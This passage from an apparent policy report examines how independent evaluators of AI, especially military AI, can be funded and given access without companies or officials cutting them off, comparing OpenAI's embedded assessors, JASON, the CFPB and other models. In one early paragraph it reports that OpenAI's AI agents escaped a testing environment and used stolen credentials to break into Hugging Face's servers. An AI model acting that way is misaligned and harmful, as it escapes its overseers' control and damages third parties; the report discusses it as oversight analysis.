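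The timing of access also matters. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but problems can arise before those tests begin. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a September post listed on Apollo Research's blog, tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development.

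OpenAI asked METR to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the investigators had been "hand-picked" and given only six days of supervised access. The investigators had warned that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides better evidence that dependence on access affects evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies could slip out of control. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected the study's design. It had offered them a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without a public announcement, and had removed some supporting details without telling readers where.

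METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it made concessions to them. It disclosed the concessions and did not report changing any conclusion because of them. But a company that knew it could leave quietly had less reason to accept an embarrassing finding.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangement fell well short of the promise.

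Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

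*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

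These publication terms are fairly good, and an evaluator of classified AI would struggle to match them, because even a description of the missing evidence might be secret. The four-month term is a bigger weakness, because OpenAI can decline to continue when it ends, as the Pentagon did with JASON.

METR's new agreement gives it considerable freedom to choose what to investigate, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can examine versions of the model saved during the run and records of suspected misbehaviour. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme but did not think it met Altman's pledge.

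This kind of access can give the public findings it would not otherwise get. NPR cites a recent METR report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development. The report led to calls for new regulation.

A military department could restrict access in similar ways, such as by giving testers an outdated version of a model or withholding records of how the system performed in the field.

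### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees at the AI company who will explain what they are looking at. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

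Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

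OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. OpenAI also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

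OpenAI has not published its evidence. The direct link to METR therefore rests on Korbak's account of a conversation, and even by his account, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated. A company could object to that without wanting to shut METR out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni acknowledged in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation. That would explain how an honest employee might break a rule, but it also makes sudden dismissal harder to defend.

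The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, since METR was among the four organizations that signed agreements six weeks later. Whether it reduced access is less clear, because the new terms were narrower than Altman's pledge but gave METR access to material that few outsiders have seen.

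The dismissals could still make METR's work harder. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed may say less to an evaluator, whatever OpenAI's real reason for firing their colleagues.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has gone further against a company that sells it AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's highly restricted classified networks. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful use cases" without limits, because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention. In February Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and it effectively bars defence contractors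 and Pentagon offices from doing business with the company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In the summer, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and found the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the parallel case. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

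Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations filed a brief in support on 20 October. They argued that the Pentagon's security rationale was a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before taking any formal steps. They also warned that the ruling applies to every defence contractor, since Congress gave that court sole authority over such designations. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

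The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in not letting a vendor decide which lawful operations it may carry out. If it had simply stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would probably have had little basis for a lawsuit. But the designation also affected the company's business with other defence contractors.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence of how much pressure the Pentagon will put on a company that depends on its business, but weak evidence of how it would treat an evaluator. Anthropic was a supplier seeking limits on how its customer used a product, whereas an evaluator reports on whether a product works and leaves its use to others. A court could therefore uphold the designation and still object to punishing an evaluator for an unfavourable result.

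The designation could also force a cleared evaluator with a Pentagon contract to give up work for Anthropic or stop using Claude to run its tests, depending on how broadly the Pentagon applied the ban. If the evaluator installed its own testing software on a military network, the Pentagon might treat the evaluator as a supplier too.

### Proposals for independent evaluation

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. The federation says that AI safety claims now rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. That overstates the case, since government institutes also test models, but even METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request.

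Money from a clearinghouse would give evaluators some independence from the companies they assess, much as the central pool did for auditors in Gujarat. But to evaluate military AI, they would still need a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor and a government agency that needs their work.

A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for strengthening Executive Order 14409 so that the government relies on verifiable evidence about AI rather than on trust in institutions. The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

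Congress has gone further on military AI, though it has relied on the Pentagon's own staff. Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary of defense to form a team, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, to assess the AI models the department uses. The team could set common standards and find faults that individual programmes had missed. But the office leading it also buys AI models. The team's funding has to come from a separate appropriation, as does funding for any testing duties in the fiscal 2027 act.

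## Ways of funding an evaluator that are harder to cut off

Congress has tried several ways to protect an oversight body's funding from hostile officials. Most block one kind of cut but leave others possible, and some also make a poor evaluator harder to replace.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

Congress can give an evaluator multiple-year or no-year money, which stays available after the fiscal year ends. An official then can't cut the funding by waiting for it to expire on 30 September, and the evaluator can keep working if Congress passes the next budget late.

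No-year money, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, did not protect the inspectors general council, because OMB refused to release it. Congress can also redirect such money. Comer's rewritten bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would transfer whatever remained in the council's fund, including tuition it had already collected.

For decades Congress approved funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported public radio and television stations, two years in advance so that politicians angry about a programme could not immediately punish the corporation. In July 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The corporation began closing within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. Cancelling the money required a vote in both chambers, but the Senate needed only a simple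 majority because the president had proposed the cut under the Impoundment Control Act.

Accountability is only modestly weaker, because Congress can still take back the funds, even though it has fewer routine occasions to ask how the money was spent.

### A legal duty to keep the contract

Section 222, the 2019 law on JASON, requires the Pentagon to seek the group's advice and to give 180 days' notice before ending the arrangement. The House version would have required the Pentagon to seek a contract with JASON, but negotiators settled for an "arrangement" in whatever form the under secretary thought appropriate, according to the conference text (U.S. Congress, 2019). They also expected all the studies to run "under one agreement with the Department", as before. Congress therefore kept the reliance on a single agreement that had cut off JASON's other customers in 2019.

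The section requires the secretary to tell the defence committees by 1 March each year how much the Pentagon spent on JASON and which studies the group did. This report costs almost nothing and would show a fall from 12 studies to two even if nobody had ended the contract.

A stronger law would define termination to include expiry, a cancelled request for bids and a long gap without orders. It would also set a minimum yearly order and make the department pay for staff and secure rooms during the notice period. Even then, the department could not pay if Congress appropriated nothing or OMB withheld the money.

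A duty to contract with an evaluator can force a department to buy work it doesn't want. That is a fair objection to compulsory advice, which an indifferent official can ignore. The objection is weaker for testing, because commanders and members of Congress can use the results even if the programme office doesn't want them.

### Several sponsors with separate contracts

JASON had many customers but only one open-ended contract. If the Energy Department and an intelligence agency had each held their own contracts with MITRE, the Pentagon could have ended its own without cutting off the others. The NNSA's rescue of JASON worked roughly this way, but the agency had to write its contract after the crisis began.

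Sponsors protect an evaluator best if they want different answers. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that studies air pollution, was set up in 1980 to draw its core funding about equally from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. The regulator might welcome evidence that exhaust fumes are harmful, and manufacturers might welcome evidence that they are not, so each has some reason to stop the other from steering the work. An evaluator of military AI would struggle to find such a pair. The Pentagon and the Energy Department both answer to the president, and the Office of Management and Budget apportions money to both.

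Pooling the money creates another weak point. The 72 member offices of the inspectors general council (CIGIE) contribute an average of about $212,000 a year each, so losing an average member would reduce the council's contributions by about 1.4%. The members vote on the contributions and the council's budget, according to CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. Neither the number of contributors nor their votes protected the council once the money was in a single fund that OMB could close.

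With several sponsors, each can assume that another has checked the evaluator's work, so nobody may feel responsible for doing it. Separate contracts also require separate invoices, audits and security paperwork, which are a heavy burden for a small organization.

### A federally funded research centre

A federally funded research and development centre is an organization that a university, non-profit or company runs for the government under a long-term agreement. MITRE runs several, and the Institute for Defense Analyses runs the one that supplied analysts to DOT&E. Under long-standing federal rules, an agreement can last up to five years, and the agency must review the centre before renewing the agreement. The centre gets unusual access to sensitive government and company data. In return, it generally may not compete with ordinary companies for federal work.

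A government-sponsored research centre suits classified testing because its sponsor has formally recognized a long-term need for it, which makes a facility clearance easier to keep. The head of the sponsoring agency normally decides whether to continue the sponsorship, so a contracting officer can't end it alone.

The agreement does not guarantee any volume of work, so an unwelcome evaluator could have four years left on it and receive no orders. In 2025 the Institute for Defense Analyses kept its centre while its work for DOT&E stopped. Congress also limits how many staff-years the Pentagon may buy from its centres each year.

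The same agency usually sponsors a centre, sets its tasks and reviews its performance. A centre that tests the Pentagon's AI would be safer from defunding with a sponsor elsewhere, such as the Energy Department, although it would still need the Pentagon's permission to see the systems. Another drawback is the lack of competition, which leaves the sponsor with few rivals to compare with a centre on price or quality.

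### Industry fees and levies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, charges licence holders hourly fees for particular reviews and annual fees for its general work. By law, the fees must cover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities. But they largely repay the Treasury for money that Congress appropriates, so the commission can't simply run on them if Congress appropriates nothing. Its money also goes through apportionment, like any other agency's. Such fees weaken the argument that a cut would save taxpayers money, but they do little else to prevent a cut.

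The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is better protected from funding cuts. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from listed companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects. The board is a non-profit corporation that collects the money itself, so it doesn't need Congress to appropriate funds each year or OMB to release them.

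However, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget and fee every year and could reduce them. Congress could also repeal the law that created the board. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use a budget bill to abolish the board and give its duties to the commission. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority.

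Money from a levy must also reach the evaluator without passing through the agency under examination. The Federal Housing Finance Agency charges the mortgage companies it regulates, and its inspector general depends on the same money. Government Executive reported that the agency's head had moved to slash the inspector general's budget.

A 0.5% charge on $4 billion of military AI contracts would raise $20 million a year. Contractors would probably add it to their prices, so the Pentagon would end up paying much of it. But no programme office would decide each year whether the evaluator deserved the money. Congress would have to pass a law to set this up, because agencies must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury.

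Those who pay a levy will also lobby over how the evaluator uses it. In 2024 Congress lowered the hourly fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies developing advanced reactors. An AI levy could bring similar pressure for fewer tests. The evaluator would also gain financially if the Pentagon bought more AI.

### Funding outside yearly appropriations

Congress gave the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) unusually thorough protection. The CFPB regulates lenders, so it has powers that an evaluator would lack, but its funding law shows how much protection Congress can provide. Each quarter, the director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which must transfer it, up to a yearly cap.

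The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) describes the law's other defences. The money stays available until spent, is held in an account at a Federal Reserve bank and is exempt from apportionment. Congress's appropriations committees may not review the transfers. The original cap for fiscal 2013 was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or about $598 million, and it rose each year with an index of employment costs.

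In May 2024 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the funding law is a valid appropriation, rejecting opponents' argument that it took away Congress's constitutional power over spending. Congress could therefore probably fund an AI evaluator by a standing formula too.

Congress can still cut funding that is set by a standing formula. In July 2025 it lowered the rate from 12% to 6.5%, which reduced the cap for fiscal 2025 from $823 million to $446 million. Some members have introduced bills to set the cap at zero.

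#### The director who would not ask

The executive found a different weakness in the CFPB's funding, the requirement that the director request the money. In February 2025 Trump fired the bureau's director and later put Vought, who also runs OMB, in charge. Vought declined to request any more money that year, calling the bureau's reserves "excessive". Mick Mulvaney, the acting director in 2018, had also requested nothing for one quarter and spent reserves instead. Under Vought the bureau's balance fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September.

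In November 2025 Vought adopted a new legal argument from the Justice Department. By law, the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department read to mean profits. The Federal Reserve had begun losing money in 2022, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer.

The CFPB's *Funds transfer requests*, a public log that Congress requires, lists no letter to the Federal Reserve between 8 February 2025 and 9 January 2026. Earlier directors wrote almost every quarter, so outsiders could see the gap.

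Three federal judges rejected Vought's position. On 30 December 2025, in a case brought by the employees' union and others, Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the lapse in funding "manufactured", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* (2025). Vought asked for $145 million ten days later.

In March 2026, in a case brought by three community groups, Judge Edward Davila ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to keep requesting money from the Federal Reserve, with no end date. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026), Davila pointed out that reading the law to allow funding only from the Federal Reserve's profits would probably deprive the bureau of money during an economic crisis, when consumers most needed it. Law360's *Rise Economy et al v. Vought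 et al* shows that the administration decided in May to appeal.

Judge Ann Aiken ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia on 25 September. She held that the director has a legal duty to request funds and that "combined earnings" means revenue before expenses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. The states had argued that they would lose data and systems they were legally entitled to use if the bureau ran out of money. The law governing an evaluator could likewise entitle named users to its reports, which might give them grounds to sue if its funding stopped.

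#### A duty to ask for how much?

Minnesota, one of the winning states, announced its victory in *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The title overstates the ruling, which lets the bureau's director decide how much money it reasonably needs.

Vought had already used that discretion. After the $145 million for January to March 2026, he asked for $75.8 million for April to June. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed Transfers Funds to CFPB for Agency Operations* (2026) gives $104.2 million for the same quarter of fiscal 2024. For July to September, he asked for $51.7 million. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) told the Federal Reserve that he was requesting this much only to comply with a court order and that a "significantly smaller budget" would do.

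The bureau requested a total of $272.5 million for the year, about 58% of the new cap and 37% of what it had received in fiscal 2024. Its staff fell from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 by late March 2026. The D.C. Circuit has declined to let the administration immediately lay off about half of the remaining staff, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

The law kept the bureau open, but not at full strength. A law funding an evaluator could avoid this problem by fixing the amount and the payment date, so that nobody has to request the money. Congress has done something similar for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a non-profit that funds comparisons of medical treatments. A charge on health insurance and a fixed contribution from the Treasury go into a trust fund, and the institute receives its share without a yearly vote.

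This kind of funding reduces accountability more than any other government design. Congress loses its yearly chance to redirect the work. The Congressional Research Service links large swings in the CFPB's budget to its director's near-unilateral control. Congress still questions the director at twice-yearly hearings, the Senate confirms a permanent director, and GAO audits the accounts every year.

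### Budget floors and direct requests to Congress

A budget floor is a legal minimum for an agency's funding. New York City's charter guarantees the Independent Budget Office, which checks the mayor's financial claims, funding equal to at least 10% of the budget of the mayor's own budget office. A mayor who wants to lower that minimum must therefore cut the mayor's budget office too. Congress could similarly give an AI evaluator a fixed share of Pentagon AI spending, so that its budget would grow with its workload.

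In its *Spring Semiannual Report* (2026), GAO's Office of Inspector General asks for a budget floor in fiscal 2027 to strengthen its independence from GAO, the agency it audits. GAO's leaders support the request.

A funding floor mainly prevents a parent agency from quietly moving the office's money elsewhere. If Congress writes the floor into a yearly spending law, it expires with that law. OMB can still delay releasing the money, and a hiring freeze can leave the office unable to spend it on testers. A floor also protects an office's funding even if the office does bad work.

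Sending a budget request directly to Congress gives an evaluator less protection but costs very little. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and has no power to regulate, must send its request to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) at the same time. If OMB cuts the figure, members of Congress can see how much the board originally requested, though they don't have to provide it.

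### A home in the legislature

OMB does not apportion money for Congress's own agencies; the officials who run those agencies do. If Congress put an AI evaluator inside GAO or beside it, the White House could not use apportionment to withhold its money, as it did with the inspectors general council, and the Pentagon would have no contract to cancel.

Congress could still defund it, as it defunded OTA. A legislative body can also suffer if it relies on a service funded through the executive branch. In October 2025 the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2025) complained to the leaders of both chambers about how the council's closure affected the legislative branch, whose inspectors general are members.

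A legislative evaluator would have less power over deployment as well. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give the power to carry out the law to an officer it can remove. GAO could report that a targeting system had failed its tests, but Congress probably could not give it the power to stop the military from using the system. The executive branch would also control much of the GAO staff's access to classified information.

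This design makes the evaluator strongly accountable to elected politicians, perhaps too strongly for an office that needs to report findings they dislike. A committee chair who supports a weapon made in his or her state has a motive to discourage bad news about it. A board split evenly between the parties, like OTA's, reduces that risk, though Congress still defunded OTA.

### A private endowment

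An endowment is a fund that an organization invests so that it can pay its expenses from the returns. An evaluator that draws 4% of its endowment each year would need a $500 million fund to spend $20 million a year.

The investments can also fall in value. In 2001 Ted Turner pledged $250 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that now grades how well countries secure their nuclear material. Much of the pledge depended on shares in Turner's media company, and those shares soon lost most of their value.

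An endowment needs a board that the government can't replace. In March 2025 the Trump administration removed most of the board of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress had created as an independent non-profit, and took over its headquarters. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful, but an appeals court let the administration keep control while the case continued.

Private money is much more useful where the evaluator can buy the product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is funded by car insurers, who pay when cars protect people badly. It buys many of its test cars from dealers, so it doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to crash them. Classified targeting models aren't sold to the public, so an endowed evaluator would still need a government sponsor to get access to one.

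Donors and trustees also don't answer to voters. An endowed evaluator could spend years on a question that interests its founder but matters little to the soldiers who use the system.

### Does secure money protect bad evaluators?

All these protections make it harder to punish evaluators for honest findings, but most also shield evaluators who do bad work. The failings GAO documented in the inspectors general council's Integrity Committee are a good example of this drawback.

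Congress could do little about those failings by cutting the council's direct appropriation, which was only about 8% of the council's planned fiscal 2026 budget. Congress also appropriated the money that members passed on to the council, but cutting that would have hurt every inspector general's office. The lack of a milder penalty may be one reason House Republicans turned to abolishing the council.

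But insecure funding did not improve the committee's work either. When OMB withheld the council's funds, it stopped the good work along with the bad.

One way to deal with bad work without cutting an evaluator's funding is to appoint its head for a single fixed term, so that a poor leader leaves when the term ends. This works less well if the president can fire the head sooner. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had set a five-year term and limited the grounds for removal.

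Peer review is a more direct check on the work. Government auditors who follow GAO's standards must have outsiders check their quality controls at least every three years. A classified AI evaluator would need a review more like the Gujarat re-checks, in which a second team repeated some of the measurements. For an evaluator with a $20 million budget, repeating a tenth of the tests should cost no more than about $2 million a year. The two teams should not take turns reviewing each other, because each would then have a reason to be lenient.

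A sunset date ends an organization or its funding unless Congress renews it. Congress gave the medical research institute about ten years of funding in 2010 and renewed it for another ten in 2019. This forced Congress to review the institute without a fight over its funding every year.

Sunsets can also destroy useful work. CIGIE recalls that Congress paid for a data centre in 2009 to track emergency spending. GAO urged Congress to preserve the centre's capabilities, but it closed in 2015, and officials had to rebuild those capabilities when the pandemic came. A sunset also lets opponents end an evaluator's funding by doing nothing, much as the Pentagon did with JASON. Congress could avoid that by setting a review date and continuing the funding at the same level until both chambers vote to stop it.

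Former inspectors general opposed the bill to abolish the council in a letter of 22 July, published by POGO (2026), stressing that they had served under presidents of both parties. Newhouse reported that the council's former leaders proposed reforms in September meant to preserve the watchdogs' independence.

Better management of the Integrity Committee would answer GAO's criticisms, but OMB could close the council again. Congress could prevent that by exempting the council's fund from apportionment, as it did the CFPB's. GAO's audits and the members' yearly vote on the budget would still limit waste.

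### A $20 million evaluator under three kinds of cut

Suppose an evaluator of military AI spends $20 million a year, or about $1.67 million a month. It has $10 million in reserve and gets all its income from one department.

In the first case, Congress gives the evaluator no money for the year beginning 1 October. If the evaluator holds the reserve in its own bank account, it can work until the end of March, or until mid-February if it has to keep $2.5 million for severance and unexpired leases. If the reserve is in a government account, OMB may be able to freeze it, and the evaluator could run out of money on the first day.

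In the second case, the department lets the contract lapse. The reserve can still pay the staff for six months, but they may have no classified work to do. Money alone won't maintain the evaluator's clearance, and a full rebuild might take about a year, twice as long as the reserve would last.

A second customer would make the reserve last longer. Suppose another department provides half of the evaluator's $20 million annual income under its own classified contract. When the first contract lapses, the evaluator loses only $10 million a year, which the reserve can cover for 12 months. The remaining contract also gives the government a reason to keep the clearance open.

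In the third case, OMB releases 15.6% of the year's money, the same share of the council's available funds that it released in its first apportionment of fiscal 2026.

0.156 × $20 million = $3.12 million

$3.12 million ÷ $1.67 million a month ≈ 1.9 months

Without a reserve, the evaluator runs out of money in late November. With its own reserve, it has $13.12 million and can continue for almost eight months, until late May. If the reserve is in the same frozen account, the evaluator still runs out of money in November.

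Past interruptions give some idea of whether $10 million is enough:

| Interruption | Length | Cost at $20 million a year | Would $10 million cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON between contracts, 2019 | About 5 weeks | $1.9 million | Yes |
| Inspectors general council, 2025 | About 7 weeks | $2.7 million | Yes |
| CFPB between funding requests, 2025–26 | 11 months | $18.3 million | No |
| EPA climate grantees, from 2025 | More than 20 months | More than $33 million | No |

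A six-month reserve can carry an evaluator through a short dispute but not a long lawsuit. The CFPB got through 11 months without requesting more money because it had received $494 million shortly before the requests stopped and already had a large balance. But that balance gave Vought a reason not to request more. An evaluator should agree with its sponsor in advance on what the reserve is for, or the sponsor may treat it as a substitute for the next payment.

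Building the reserve would be difficult under a cost-reimbursement contract, in which the government pays the evaluator's allowable costs and usually adds a fee. The evaluator generally can't charge the government for money it sets aside against an unforeseen cut, so the reserve has to come out of the fee. With a 5% fee, the evaluator would earn $1 million a year and need ten years to save $10 million, even if it spent none of the fee on anything else. The law limits the fee to 10% for most contracts of this type, or 15% for research and development. Even at 15%, saving $10 million would take more than three years.

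A fixed-price contract would let the evaluator keep whatever it didn't spend, but it could build its reserve by testing less. A donation or one-off government grant at the start would avoid that temptation, as long as the terms let the evaluator hold the money itself.

| Design | Congress votes no money | OMB holds money back | Department lets a contract lapse | Officials shrink the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
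| Multiple-year or no-year money | Old balance remains unless Congress takes it back | No protection | No protection | Little protection |
| Duty to contract, with notice | No protection | No protection | Protects if the law covers expiry | Protects only with a minimum order |
| Several sponsors with separate contracts | Helps if they use different appropriations | Little protection if all are in the executive | Protects if the others can cover the costs | Helps if the others keep ordering |
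| Federally funded research centre | No protection | No protection | Agreement lasts up to five years, and ending it takes a senior decision | Little protection, because orders can stop |
| Fees that repay the Treasury | No protection | No protection | No contract needed | Little protection |
| Levy that the evaluator collects | Protects until Congress changes the law | Protects | No contract needed | Whoever approves the budget can cut it |
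| Standing formula outside yearly appropriations | Protects until Congress changes the law | Protects if the law exempts it from apportionment | No contract needed | Whoever requests the money can ask for less |
| Budget floor | Protects only if a lasting law provides the money | No protection | No protection | Protects the budget, but not staff numbers |
| Direct request to Congress | Publicity only | No protection | No protection | Reveals a cut to the request |
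| Home in the legislature | No protection | Protects | No contract needed | Protects against the executive, not Congress |
| Private endowment | Protects | Protects if the evaluator holds the fund | Protects the money, but not the clearance | Protects if the government can't replace the board |
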